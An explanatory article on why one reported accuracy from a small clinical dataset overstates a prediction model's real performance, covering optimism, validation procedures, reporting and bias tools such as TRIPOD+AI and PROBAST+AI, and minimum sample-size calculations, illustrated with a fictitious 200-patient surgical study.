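# Why one reported accuracy on a small clinical dataset overstates how well a prediction model will generalise

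## What a reported accuracy is meant to tell us

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's recorded characteristics to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease now (a diagnostic model) or will have an event such as a stroke or death later (a prognostic model). The British model QR4, for instance, estimates a person's risk of a cardiovascular event within ten years. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) reports that there are more than 400 models for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, more than 300 for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the prognosis of covid-19, and that very few are in routine use.

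A prediction model is usually built from a table with one row per patient, one column per predictor (such as age, blood pressure or a laboratory value) and a final column for the outcome. Statisticians call the outcome of interest the event. A fitting procedure, such as logistic regression or the newer random forest, searches the table for a rule that links the predictors to the outcome.

In a hypothetical study, researchers have a hospital's records of 200 surgical patients, 60 of whom had a complication within 30 days. The data include 20 candidate predictors, which are the columns available to the fitting procedure, whether or not the final model uses them. The researchers build a model and report an accuracy of 90% in their paper's abstract.

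The study is fictitious, but its proportions are ordinary. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2022) examined 62 cancer studies from 2019, excluding those that used images or genetic markers. The median study considered 16 candidate predictors. The median development dataset had 647 patients and 195 events, but the lower quartile was 203 patients and 38 events, so many published models were developed on datasets about the size of the one in this example.

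Accuracy is the proportion of predictions that are correct. To calculate it for a model that outputs probabilities, researchers must first choose a threshold that turns each probability into a yes-or-no prediction. For example, they might treat any predicted risk above 50% as a prediction of "complication". Each patient then falls into one of four cells, depending on the predicted and actual outcomes.

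| | Complication | No complication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts complication | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| Model predicts none | 12 | 132 | 144 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of all patients in the two correct cells: (48 + 132) / 200 = 90%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the model flags, 48 / 60 = 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom it leaves alone, 132 / 140 = 94.3%. Accuracy is the average of the other two, weighted by how common the event is:

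accuracy = (0.30 × 0.80) + (0.70 × 0.943) = 0.90

Accuracy depends on the event rate as well as on the model. If 30% of patients have a complication, a rule that predicts "no complication" for everybody will be 70% accurate.

### Four things "trained and validated" can mean

Researchers seldom use more than one sentence of an abstract to explain how they measured accuracy. Often they write that they "trained and validated" the model on the data, which could describe at least four different procedures. Any of these could have produced the 90%.

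1. The researchers fit the model to all 200 patients and then count its correct predictions among the same 200. It gets 180 right. This is apparent performance.
2. They split the table at random into 160 patients for training and 40 for testing, the latter with 12 events. They fit several kinds of model to the 160, score each on the 40, keep the best and report its score, 36 out of 40. No model was fitted to those 40 patients, but they decided which model won.
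3. They make the same split, settle every choice using only the 160, and score one finished model on the 40, once. It gets 36 right. Here the 40 patients are a held-out test set.
4. They divide the table into five parts of 40, fit a model to four parts, test it on the fifth, and rotate until each part has served as the test. Each patient gets one prediction from a model that had not seen that patient, and 180 of the 200 predictions are right. This is cross-validation. The model that the researchers offer to doctors is usually a sixth one, fitted to all 200 patients.

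A count of 180 correct out of 200 could come from cross-validation or from apparent performance, which is measured on the same patients used to fit the model, and the count alone does not show which. Under apparent performance, a procedure that only memorised the table could get 180 or even all 200 right and still be useless on the next patient.

The word "validation" adds to the confusion, because medicine and computer science use it for different steps. The glossary of *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) sets out both usages. In medical papers, validation data usually means data used only to evaluate the model and not to build it. In computer science, it usually means data held back for tuning, which is choosing the model's settings by comparing scores, and the model is then evaluated on other data. A medical statistician could therefore reasonably read "we trained on 80% of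 patients and validated on 20%" as describing a held-out test set, while a machine-learning engineer may, just as reasonably, take the 20% to be the patients used for tuning.

Collins and colleagues also object that the term is "ill defined". They point out that a "validated" model sounds like one that has passed a test, when the label means only that somebody carried out a study called a validation. Many models that have undergone some form of validation perform poorly.

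### The number a reader wants

A doctor who reads "90%" has no interest in those 200 patients, whose outcomes the hospital already knows. The useful quantity is the expected performance of this particular fitted model on future patients in a stated setting. For accuracy one can write it as a probability. Let *f* be the finished model together with its threshold, and let *S* be the population of future patients on whom a clinic would use it. Then

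target accuracy = P( *f*(*X*) = *Y* ), with (*X*, *Y*) drawn at random from *S*

where *X* is a patient's predictor values and *Y* is whether the event happens. The target is a single number, fixed once *f* and *S* are fixed, and nobody can observe it directly. Any reported accuracy is an estimate of it, good or bad.

The specification of *S* has to cover who the patients are and where, when the clinic makes the prediction, and what counts as the event. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (Shahzad, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 48 studies that predicted live birth from tabular records. Some studies counted births per embryo transfer and others over a whole course of treatment, and the share of patients with the event ranged from 22.9% in one study to 58.5% in another. The moment of prediction also mattered. In one study, the best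 model's AUROC was 0.678 when it used only what the clinic knew before treatment, 0.725 after ovarian stimulation and 0.731 just before transfer. (AUROC is the probability that a random patient with the event receives a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.) Models whose papers never stated the moment of prediction averaged 0.910, but this figure does not estimate performance for any particular *S*, because the papers left part of *S* unstated. The high average suggests that some of these models used information no clinic would have when deciding, although a comparison between different studies cannot prove it.

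### Five sources of the gap

The distance between the reported figure and the target has several causes, and it helps to write them as a sum:

reported − target = optimism + chance + selection + leakage + change of setting

Optimism is how much better a model scores on the patients it was built from than it would on new patients from the same population, because fitting picks up accidental patterns along with real ones. Chance is the effect of which patients happen to be in the test set. With 40 test patients, each one counts for 2.5 percentage points, so replacing two hard cases with two easy ones raises the score by five points. Selection inflates the result when researchers try several models and report the highest score, which partly reflects luck. Leakage is any route by which information about the test patients reaches the model beforehand. In Shahzad and colleagues' example, this happens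 when one woman's treatment cycles appear in both the training and test sets. Change of setting is any way future patients differ from the study's patients, such as being treated at another hospital or in a later year, or having a different mix of disease.

The sum is more a way to account for the gap than a description of separate causes. Selection favours results that are high by chance, and a leak can look just like optimism, so two analysts might divide the same gap differently. Not every term applies to every study. Accuracy on a properly untouched test set includes no optimism or selection, but with 40 patients it is strongly affected by chance. Apparent performance on 200 patients is less affected by chance but may include a lot of optimism.

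The terms also differ in sign. Optimism, selection and leakage nearly always raise the reported figure. Chance is equally likely to raise or lower it, and a model may perform better in a new setting, though developers should not count on that. In the 2026 editorial *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues recommend that readers treat any figure without rigorous external validation (a test on patients from another place, period or setting) as an upper bound. This is a sensible habit but slightly too strong statistically, since an unbiased test on a few dozen patients can give too low a figure. They also complain that medical papers usually report accuracy without an interval to show how far chance could have moved it, often to two or three decimal places, and this complaint applies in full to the constructed study.

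### What the guidelines require

Two recent documents deal with evaluation. One governs what researchers must report and the other helps a reader judge what they did.

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item reporting guideline for prediction models built with regression or machine learning. It requires researchers to describe how they used the data for development and evaluation, including whether they partitioned it. Other items in the *TRIPOD+AI Checklist* cover every model-building step, including any tuning of settings and the method of internal validation (estimating performance from the development data alone), and all the measures and plots used to evaluate performance. A paper that complied would make clear which of the four procedures produced its 90%. The study could still be bad, because a team that scored its model on the training patients would satisfy these items if it reported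 doing so.

Compliance with reporting guidelines is low. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (2026) reviewed 53 studies and found that those using machine learning met on average 28% of the TRIPOD+AI checklist, while those using conventional statistics met 38% of the older TRIPOD checklist. Because the two groups were scored on different checklists, the ten-point difference matters less than the low scores in both.

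PROBAST+AI, the 2025 tool by Moons and colleagues, is for judging. It replaces a 2019 version called PROBAST and has 34 questions, 16 about how researchers developed the model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The evaluation part yields a rating of risk of bias, which means the potential for systematic error in the performance estimate. Seven of its questions concern the analysis, and several line up with terms in the sum above:

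- Did the researchers avoid relying on apparent performance alone? (optimism)
- Was the sample size reasonable? (chance)
- If they split the data, is there evidence that they avoided leakage? (leakage)
- If they used cross-validation or a similar method, did they repeat every model-building step inside it? (selection and optimism)

Another question is whether the researchers used appropriate measures, such as calibration (agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates) alongside discrimination (how well the model ranks patients). The remaining two questions cover missing data and datasets in which the researchers artificially balanced the numbers of patients with and without the event. Changes of setting mostly fall under a separate heading, applicability, where the reader judges whether the study's patients, predictors and outcome match the intended use.

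A reader of the constructed study cannot answer the questions about apparent performance, leakage or repeated steps from "trained and validated, 90% accuracy". The answer to the question about measures is no, because accuracy measures neither calibration nor discrimination. The study also has 60 events for 20 candidate predictors, which is three events per predictor, and reviewers have traditionally been uneasy with fewer than ten.

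### How often studies fall short

The standard account of risk of bias in machine-learning prediction models is *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, by Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2021). They searched PubMed for articles from 2018 and 2019, found 24,814, screened a random tenth and included 152 studies across all medical specialties. The studies contained 1,429 models, an average of more than nine each, and the reviewers assessed only the one that each paper recommended. Using the 2019 PROBAST, they rated 133 of the 152 developed models (88%) at high risk of bias. When they included 19 external validations, 148 of 171 analyses (87%) were at high risk. The most common source of bias was the statistical analysis. 85 of the models had too few events for their candidate predictors, and only 76 came from studies that had dealt with overfitting and optimism. The reviewers also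 remarked on an overreliance on accuracy.

Those studies are now seven or eight years old, but the newest reviews report similar results. *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (Ghimire, Chari and colleagues, 2026) covered 1,063 studies published since 2015, many of which used scans as well as tables. It rated 962 (90%) at high risk of bias, 101 at unclear risk and none at low risk. It also counted how often studies in this field used each of the designs that "trained and validated" can refer to. Of the studies, 15% reported apparent performance only, 40% used cross-validation or another resampling method, 12% used a random split, and 32% tested on separate data. These categories do not distinguish studies that left the test part of a split untouched from studies that used it to guide the modelling.

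*Machine Learning for Predicting Delayed Graft Function and Graft Survival* (2026) rated 208 of 212 kidney transplantation reports (98%) at high risk of bias. Of the 156 reports that presented multivariable models, 44 had no internal validation and 49 used only a random split. Shahzad and colleagues reviewed 48 fertility studies that used only tabular data and found 47 at high or unclear risk of bias.

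There are exceptions. *Multivariable Prognostic Models for Age‐Related Macular Degeneration* (2026) rated half of 20 studies at low risk of bias and only three at high risk. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* (2026) used PROBAST+AI, which rates model development and evaluation separately, and found that 64 of 84 studies did badly on development and 50 on evaluation.

All these percentages should be read with some care. Under PROBAST, one bad domain makes the whole study high risk, so a slightly undersized study can get the same rating as a badly flawed one. *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* (2023), which drew on 139 systematic reviews, found that these trends were stable over time but that agreement between people applying PROBAST was low. I would therefore not treat the difference between 87% and 90% as meaningful.

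A high-risk rating also doesn't measure how inflated a figure is. Ghimire and colleagues pooled the AUROCs in their review and got 0.86. They got the same result for the 241 studies with validation on another site or a later period, and for the 71 not at high risk, and concluded that weak studies do not explain the high average. But this comparison is limited because it used different models for different tasks, rather than the same model under lenient and strict tests. The pooled studies also vary so much that the AUROC of a new one could plausibly be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.94, so considerable inflation could go unnoticed. In the fertility review, where every model at least predicted the same kind of outcome, the average was 0.814 for models tested only internally and 0.756 for those tested on a later period or at another centre. This drop was in the expected direction but was not statistically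 significant.

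## Optimism: testing a model on the patients it was built from

Apparent performance is the easiest figure to produce, because it takes no extra patients or fitting. Gene-expression researchers call the procedure resubstitution, and *Evaluating Microarray-based Classifiers*, an overview of methods in that field, describes it as "from a statistical point of view by far the worst" way to evaluate a model.

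Suppose a team fits a model *f* to *n* patients, where patient *i* has predictor values xᵢ and outcome yᵢ. Then

apparent accuracy = (number of the *n* patients for whom *f*(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / *n*

optimism = apparent accuracy − P( *f*(*X*) = *Y* ), with (*X*, *Y*) a new patient from the same population

For error rates, optimism is the true rate minus the apparent rate, so it is still positive when the apparent figure is too good. One model's optimism depends partly on which patients happened to be sampled. Most of the theory therefore concerns expected optimism, the average over all datasets of that size that could be drawn from the population.

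In *How Biased is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, Efron (1986) simulated 100 datasets of 20 cases each, with two predictors, and fitted a logistic regression to each dataset. The apparent error averaged 25.4% and the true error 34.2%, so the expected optimism was almost nine percentage points. The apparent error was below the true error in 80% of the datasets.

### Why fitting produces optimism

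It helps to compare the fitted model with the best model of the same type, meaning the one a researcher would choose with unlimited data. On the training patients the fitted model does at least as well as the best one, because the fitting procedure searched for the rule with the lowest error on exactly those patients. On new patients it can do no better than the best one, by definition. Nobody used the training patients to choose the best model, so its expected error is the same on both groups. On average, then,

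apparent error of fitted model ≤ error of best model ≤ error of fitted model on new patients

Optimism thus has two parts. The fitted model looks better than the best possible model of its type, and it is really worse. (Strictly, the argument requires the fitting procedure to minimise the same error that the researcher reports. Logistic regression minimises a different one from the error rate, but the direction is nearly always the same.)

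Efron turned the size of the gap into a formula. Imagine the same *n* patients with the same recorded characteristics, and let chance decide their outcomes a second time. Write yᵢ for the original outcome, y′ᵢ for the fresh one, and ŷᵢ for the prediction of the model fitted to the original outcomes. Expanding the squares gives

E(y′ᵢ − ŷᵢ)² − E(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² = 2 [ E(yᵢŷᵢ) − E(yᵢ)E(ŷᵢ) ] = 2 cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

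The squared terms cancel because both outcomes have the same distribution. The cross terms do not cancel, because the prediction depends on the original outcome and is independent of the fresh one. Averaging over the patients gives the result for squared error:

expected optimism = (2/*n*) × [ cov(y₁, ŷ₁) + … + cov(yₙ, ŷₙ) ]

Each covariance measures how much a patient's outcome moves the prediction for that patient. If one patient recovers unusually well by chance, the fitted line bends a little towards that patient, and the model then appears to have predicted the chance recovery. When the team leaves a patient out of the fitting, that patient's outcome can't affect the prediction, so the covariance and the optimism are both zero.

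### Linear regression with 100 patients and 20 predictors

In ordinary linear regression one can work out the sum exactly. The predictions are a fixed matrix times the outcomes, ŷ = *H*y, where *H* = *X*(*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ and *X* is the table of predictor values. If the outcomes contain independent noise with variance σ², the covariance between yᵢ and ŷᵢ is σ² times the *i*-th diagonal entry of *H*. Those entries add up to *p*, the number of fitted coefficients (counting the intercept, if there is one), because

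trace(*H*) = trace( (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*X* ) = trace of the *p* × *p* identity matrix = *p*

The expected optimism is therefore 2*p*σ²/*n*.

Suppose a model with 20 coefficients is fitted to 100 patients, and the true relationship is linear. A model with the true coefficients would have an expected squared error of σ², all of it noise. The fitted model has an expected training error of σ²(1 − *p*/*n*) = 0.8σ² and an expected error on fresh outcomes of σ²(1 + *p*/*n*) = 1.2σ². The difference is 0.4σ², which matches the formula. A researcher who publishes the training error can therefore expect to report a lower error than the true coefficients would give, while the fitted model's expected error on fresh outcomes is 50% higher than its expected training error.

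Fresh outcomes for the same patients are an easier test than new patients, who have new combinations of predictor values. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, work out the difference. When the predictors follow a normal distribution and the linear model is correct, the optimism for entirely new patients is

(σ²*p*/*n*) × [ 2 + (*p* + 1)/(*n* − *p* − 1) ]

With 100 patients and 20 coefficients, this raises the error from 1.2σ² to about 1.25σ². The correction is small here but becomes very large as the number of coefficients approaches the number of patients. The table shows this for 100 patients, with all errors given as multiples of σ².

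| Coefficients | Training error | Error on fresh outcomes, same patients | Error on new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.02 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 5.21 |

The training error improves all the way down the table while the model gets steadily worse.

For methods that have no simple list of coefficients, statisticians use the same covariances to define an effective number of coefficients. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) recounts that Efron later defined the degrees of freedom of any modelling procedure as the sum of these covariances divided by σ². For ordinary linear regression, this equals *p*.

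### Perfect scores on coin flips

The same formula applies to accuracy. Suppose we code the event as 1 and its absence as 0, and the model also predicts either 0 or 1. The squared error for a patient is then 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the average squared error is the error rate.

If the outcomes are coin flips, unrelated to anything in the table, every rule has a true accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing. A fair coin coded as 0 or 1 has a variance of 1/4, so if a rule reproduces every training patient's outcome, each covariance is 1/4. The expected optimism is then 2 × 1/4 = 1/2, which is the gap between the apparent accuracy of 100% and the true accuracy of 50%.

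A nearest-neighbour rule predicts for each patient the outcome of the most similar patient in the training table. When the rule is tested on that same table, each patient's closest match is their own record, so every prediction is correct. *Improvements on Cross-Validation* (Efron and Tibshirani, 1997) uses this example and credits it to a 1984 book by Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone. The score is perfect even with a single useless predictor, provided no two patients share a value, and whether there are 60 patients or a million.

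A linear rule, which adds up weighted predictors and checks whether the total is positive, can also memorise the outcomes of the patients it was built from if it has enough predictors. Suppose 60 patients each have 60 predictors made of random numbers, and a coin flip decides each outcome. The rule classifies every patient correctly if its weights make the total +1 for each patient with the event and −1 for each patient without it. Finding those weights means solving 60 equations in 60 unknowns, and with random continuous predictors there is always a solution, however the coins land.

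A linear rule can usually separate 60 patients perfectly with fewer than 60 predictors, even if their outcomes are random. Cover and Efron give a theorem that counts how many of the 2ᴺ possible labellings of *N* points a linear rule with *d* weights can produce. The number is twice the sum of the first *d* binomial coefficients of *N* − 1. For 60 patients with random outcomes, the chance of perfect separation is under 1% with 20 weights, exactly 50% with 30 and over 99% with 40. The change is more abrupt in larger datasets. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) restates Cover's result that, as the dataset grows, the probability of separating coin-flip labels approaches 1 if there are more than half as many predictors as patients, and 0 if there are fewer.

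Logistic regression has a finite solution only if no such dividing line exists, as *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) explains. If one does exist, the coefficients grow without limit and the fitted risks approach 0% and 100%, which is something of a warning. Many other methods return the perfect score without one. In published clinical work, models fitted to five schizophrenia trials had apparent balanced accuracies (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 74.6% to 100%.

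### What makes optimism larger

In the original TRIPOD statement, *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, Collins, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) attribute the optimism of apparent performance to having too few events for the number of candidate predictors and to using the data to select among those predictors.

The number of events matters more than the number of patients because patients with the event are usually the scarcer group. A dataset of 1,000 patients with 10 deaths has only ten examples of death, and with enough candidate predictors, some will distinguish those ten patients by chance. The usual measure is events per variable, which is the number of events divided by the number of candidate predictors. (If most patients have the event, those without it are the scarcer group.) *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic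 Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies* (Moons, de Groot and colleagues, 2014), which presents the CHARMS checklist, also bases this measure on the candidates, not the predictors kept in the final model. The constructed surgical study therefore has three events per variable even if its published model uses only five of the 20 candidates.

An experiment in *Merging microarray data, robust feature selection, and predicting prognosis in prostate cancer* (Wang, Do and colleagues, 2007) shows why this rule is right, even though it may seem harsh on a model with only five predictors. The team simulated 20 datasets, each with 60 patients in two groups and 6,200 variables of pure noise. A search procedure added variables one at a time, always choosing the most helpful. In every dataset, it needed only 8 to 11 variables to classify all 60 patients correctly. If the team had fixed eleven noise variables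 in advance, perfect separation would have been almost impossible. The optimism came from the thousands of variables that the procedure tried and dropped, which do not appear in the final model.

The same thing happened with their real data. A seven-gene model correctly classified all 62 prostate tumours as low or high grade. When the researchers repeated the whole search, leaving out each tumour in turn and predicting its grade, they got 43 of the 62 right. Calling every tumour low grade would also have got 43 right, because 43 of the tumours were low grade.

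In *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data*, Simon (2003) reports a more extreme simulation, with 20 random profiles of 6,000 genes divided arbitrarily into two classes. The model made no errors on its training data in 98.2% of the simulated datasets, and in the rest it made one.

Optimism also occurs in ordinary clinical tables, which have far fewer columns than gene studies. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021) reports a logistic regression with 17 coefficients, fitted to records of 200 transplant recipients, of whom 138 developed anaemia and 62 did not. For the error measure that logistic regression minimises, the sum of the covariances should be about 17 in large samples, one for each coefficient. Across 100 simulated sets of outcomes, the estimated sum averaged 23. With 62 patients in the smaller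 group, the optimism was about a third larger than the number of coefficients suggests, even without any selection of predictors.

Optimism also depends on the type of model. Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014) compared logistic regression with more flexible methods in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, using three cohorts of patients with head and neck cancer or head injuries. They copied each cohort several times to make a large artificial population and generated new outcomes from a known model. They then built models on samples of increasing size from one half of the population and tested them on the other half. Optimism in the AUROC fell as the samples grew, fastest for logistic regression. For random forests it mostly stayed above 0.01 even with more than 200 events per variable.

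A random forest averages many decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the patients. Any given patient appears in about 63% of the resamples, so most of the trees used to predict a training patient's outcome were grown with that outcome in the data. The forest therefore partly copies the patient's own outcome, as a nearest-neighbour rule would. Yet van der Ploeg and colleagues found that forests predicted new outcomes about as well as logistic regression did. This copying may have helped the forests, since the same predictor values could occur in both halves of the data. High optimism makes the apparent score uninformative, but the model can still be good.

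### Do penalties or simplicity make the apparent score safe?

A researcher might object that apparent performance is acceptable when a careful team uses modern methods. Penalised regression keeps the coefficients from fitting the data too closely, and a simple model has little capacity to overfit.

The covariance formula supports part of the objection. Ridge regression shrinks all the coefficients towards zero. Its effective number of coefficients is the sum of eⱼ/(eⱼ + γ), where γ is the strength of the penalty and the eⱼ (the eigenvalues of *X*ᵀ*X*) describe how much the predictors vary. With 100 patients and 20 uncorrelated, standardised predictors, each eⱼ is about 100. A penalty of γ = 100 halves the effective number from 20 to 10, and the optimism falls from 0.4σ² to 0.2σ². The optimism reaches zero only with an infinite penalty, when the model ignores the predictors.

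The lasso is a penalty that removes some predictors entirely. Rosset and Tibshirani cite a proof that, with normally distributed noise, its expected optimism on fresh outcomes is 2σ²/*n* times the expected number of predictors it keeps. Unlike in the noise experiments, the discarded predictors seem to add no optimism, because the lasso also shrinks the coefficients of the predictors it keeps, which offsets the advantage they gained from the search. Stepwise selection does not shrink them. The proof assumes that the researcher fixed the penalty beforehand, but researchers nearly always tune it on the same data.

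That dependence on the data is a serious weakness in small studies. The 2015 TRIPOD statement recommended shrinkage and penalties to address overfitting. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023), a later guideline from some of the same people, still recommends them but warns that they can be of very limited effect when the sample is small. A small dataset contains little information about how strong the penalty should be.

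Results from real data also show that a penalty does not guarantee low optimism. In *Feature selection and validated predictive performance in the domain of Legionella pneumophila*, a study of the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, the lasso model's AUROC had an optimism of 0.056, close to the 0.064 of an unpenalised decision tree. The random forest's optimism was only 0.005, the opposite of what the simulations would suggest. But its validated AUROC was 0.975, which left little room for optimism because an AUROC cannot exceed 1.

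As for simplicity, a simple model chosen in advance does have an apparent score close to its real one. Whether the score is any good is another matter. *Prediction of intracranial findings on CT-scans by alternative modelling techniques* compared eight methods on one clinical dataset, and four of them show the range:

| Method | Mean AUROC, training | Mean AUROC, test | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
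| Logistic regression | 0.789 | 0.772 | 0.017 |
| Decision tree, default settings | 0.556 | 0.537 | 0.019 |
| Bayes network | 0.808 | 0.743 | 0.065 |
| Support vector machine | 0.740 | 0.578 | 0.162 |

The default tree had almost as little optimism as logistic regression but was barely better than guessing. The support vector machine, a flexible method, had a respectable training score but did poorly on data it had not seen. A team choosing by training score would have picked the Bayes network over logistic regression and got the worse model. Because optimism differs so much between methods, apparent scores are as unreliable for ranking models as for reporting their performance. A model that is simple only because a search discarded everything else, like the seven-gene model for prostate tumours, does not count as simple here.

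### When optimism becomes negligible

For a regression model whose predictors the researchers chose beforehand, optimism is proportional to *p*/*n*. To bring 2*p*σ²/*n* below 5% of σ², a linear model needs more than 40 patients per coefficient, or about 800 for 20 coefficients. Efron used a logistic regression with two coefficients to predict whether a professional football player's field-goal kicks succeeded, based on their distance. Fitted to 100 kicks, the model had an apparent error of 31.0% and an estimated optimism of only 1.2 percentage points. When Efron refitted it to a random 20 of those kicks, the estimated optimism was 6.6 points.

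Van der Ploeg and colleagues counted how many events per variable logistic regression needed before its AUROC optimism fell below 0.01, a limit they admit is arbitrary. It needed 18 to 23 in the traumatic brain injury cohort, but 55 to 127 in most of the scenarios based on head and neck cancer. No single ratio is safe for every dataset, and sample size formulas account for more of a dataset's characteristics. The surgical study had three events per variable, far below any of these figures. Its optimism can't reasonably be assumed to be small, but it could be estimated with the bootstrap and subtracted.

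For flexible methods, even a large sample may not remove the optimism. A nearest-neighbour rule scores 100% on its training data however many patients there are, and a forest's apparent score can stay too high long after its real performance has levelled off. The apparent score of such a model is of little use at any sample size, so the model has to be tested on patients whose outcomes were not used to fit it.

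## Sample size: how many patients a model needs

A small dataset makes a model worse, because it contains too little information to estimate the coefficients well. It also makes the estimate of the model's performance less precise. Extra test patients help only with the precision. If the surgical team fitted its model to 200 patients and tested it on 100,000 others, it would know the model's accuracy almost exactly, but the model would be no better.

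Better testing cannot remove the part of optimism due to damage to the model. Only more patients, fewer coefficients or outside information can reduce that damage.

### Shrinkage

An overfitted logistic regression predicts risks that are too extreme. They are too high for patients with above-average risk and too low for patients with below-average risk.

Shrinkage corrects for this. Researchers multiply every coefficient by a single number *S*, the global shrinkage factor, and then re-estimate the intercept so that the average predicted risk still matches the observed event rate:

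log-odds of the event = α* + *S* × (β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

*Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that predicts death within a year for patients with diabetes who are starting dialysis. Its developers had data on 394 patients, 84 of whom died, and estimated a shrinkage factor of 0.903. A factor of 1 means no correction, and smaller values mean more overfitting. Smoking multiplied the odds of death by 1.88 in the original model and by 1.77 after shrinkage.

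Researchers planning a study need to predict *S* before they have any data. Riley and colleagues use an approximation by van Houwelingen and Le Cessie:

*S* = 1 − *p*/LR

Here *p* is the number of candidate coefficients, not counting the intercept. LR is the likelihood ratio statistic, which measures how much better the model fits the training data than a model with no predictors. A useless predictor adds about 1 to LR on average, so *p*/LR is roughly the share of the apparent fit that chance alone would produce.

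### The minimum sample size

The likelihood ratio statistic grows with the number of patients *n*. It also depends on the Cox–Snell R², which extends the idea of "variance explained" to yes-or-no outcomes:

LR = −*n* ln(1 − R²apparent)

The apparent R² is itself optimistic. The value to expect in new patients, written simply as R², is about *S* × R²apparent. Substituting both relations into the formula for *S* and solving for *n* gives

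*n* = *p* / [ (*S* − 1) × ln(1 − R²/*S*) ]

Riley and colleagues recommend a shrinkage factor of at least 0.9. With 20 candidate coefficients and an expected R² of 0.1,

*n* = 20 / [ (−0.1) × ln(1 − 0.1/0.9) ] = 1,698

An R² of 0.1 is less pessimistic than it may look, because the Cox–Snell R² cannot reach 1 for yes-or-no outcomes. Its maximum is 0.71 when 30% of patients have the event, so 0.1 is about 14% of the maximum, close to the 15% that researchers often assume when they have no earlier study to go by. Even if the surgical predictors were much stronger, with an R² of 0.3, the team would need about 490 patients, and the study has 200.

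The formula can also be solved for *S*. With 200 patients, 20 coefficients and an R² of 0.1, the expected shrinkage factor is about 0.53, so the coefficients are nearly twice as large as they should be. If the correction leaves the prediction for a patient at the average risk of 30% unchanged, a predicted risk of 80% should fall to about 58%, and one of 5% should rise to about 12%.

Riley, Ensor and colleagues, in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* (2020), set out four criteria for yes-or-no outcomes, including this one. A study should meet all of them, so the largest sample size is the one that counts. For the surgical study, three of the criteria give these minimums:

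| Target | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate the overall event rate to within 5 percentage points | 323 |
| Keep optimism in R², as a share of its maximum, to 0.05 | about 525 |
| Achieve a shrinkage factor of at least 0.9 | 1,698 |

The remaining criterion limits the average error in the predicted risks. Riley and colleagues calculate that keeping this error to 5 percentage points takes 461 patients for a model with only 10 candidate coefficients when the event rate is 30%.

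The target of 323 patients applies even to a model with no predictors, which would give every patient the average risk. With 200 patients, the 95% confidence interval for a 30% complication rate runs from about 24% to 36%. The surgical team therefore can't estimate the average risk very precisely, let alone how it varies with 20 characteristics.

The cut-off of 0.9 is a convention, and a model does not suddenly become useful on reaching it. In this example, the expected shrinkage factor rises fastest at first, from 0.53 with 200 patients to 0.68 with 400, 0.81 with 800 and 0.90 with 1,698.

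### Why ten events per predictor is a poor rule

For decades the usual advice was to have at least ten events for each candidate predictor. Under this rule the surgical team would need 200 events, or about 670 patients, far fewer than 1,698.

The rule of ten events per variable comes mainly from simulations in the 1990s, which focused more on the bias and precision of coefficients than on the accuracy of predicted risks. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* (van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) examined why three well-known simulation studies disagreed about the rule. One supported ten events per variable, another found severe problems mainly between two and four, and the third found that substantial problems could persist above ten.

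Van Smeden and colleagues simulated 10,000 datasets in each of 465 scenarios and found that the results could depend heavily on a few datasets in which the predictors perfectly separated patients with the event from those without it. Earlier teams had used different methods to detect and remove such datasets. Van Smeden's team concluded that the evidence for rules of this kind was weak.

A fixed ratio also doesn't account for how well the predictors work or how common the event is. Riley, Snell and colleagues calculated that a new diagnostic model for Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, needs at least 4.8 events per coefficient, while a model for recurrent blood clots needs 23. Even with *p* and R² fixed, the required ratio changes with the event rate. At an event rate of 30%, the 1,698 patients in the worked example include 509 events, or 25.5 per coefficient. At 10%, they include 170,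 or 8.5 per coefficient. The maximum R² is 0.48 at the lower rate, so an R² of 0.1 represents a stronger model, and stronger patterns are easier to tell from noise.

Whichever method researchers use to calculate sample size, they need to count every coefficient they consider, including those for candidate predictors that a search tries and drops. A tumour grade with three categories takes two coefficients, and a curved relationship with age takes at least two.

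*Peripheral blood T-lymphocyte subsets provide prediction of early postoperative recurrence*, a lung cancer study, wrongly assesses its sample size using only the predictors it selected, rather than all the candidates. Its researchers had 670 patients, 136 events and 23 candidate predictors, or 5.9 events per candidate. They used the data to select five predictors, recalculated the ratio as 27.2 events per predictor and judged their sample adequate. They also entered five predictors into the minimum sample size calculation, with an assumed R² of 0.15. With all 23 candidates and the same R², the shrinkage criterion alone requires about 1,260 patients, nearly twice as many as they had.

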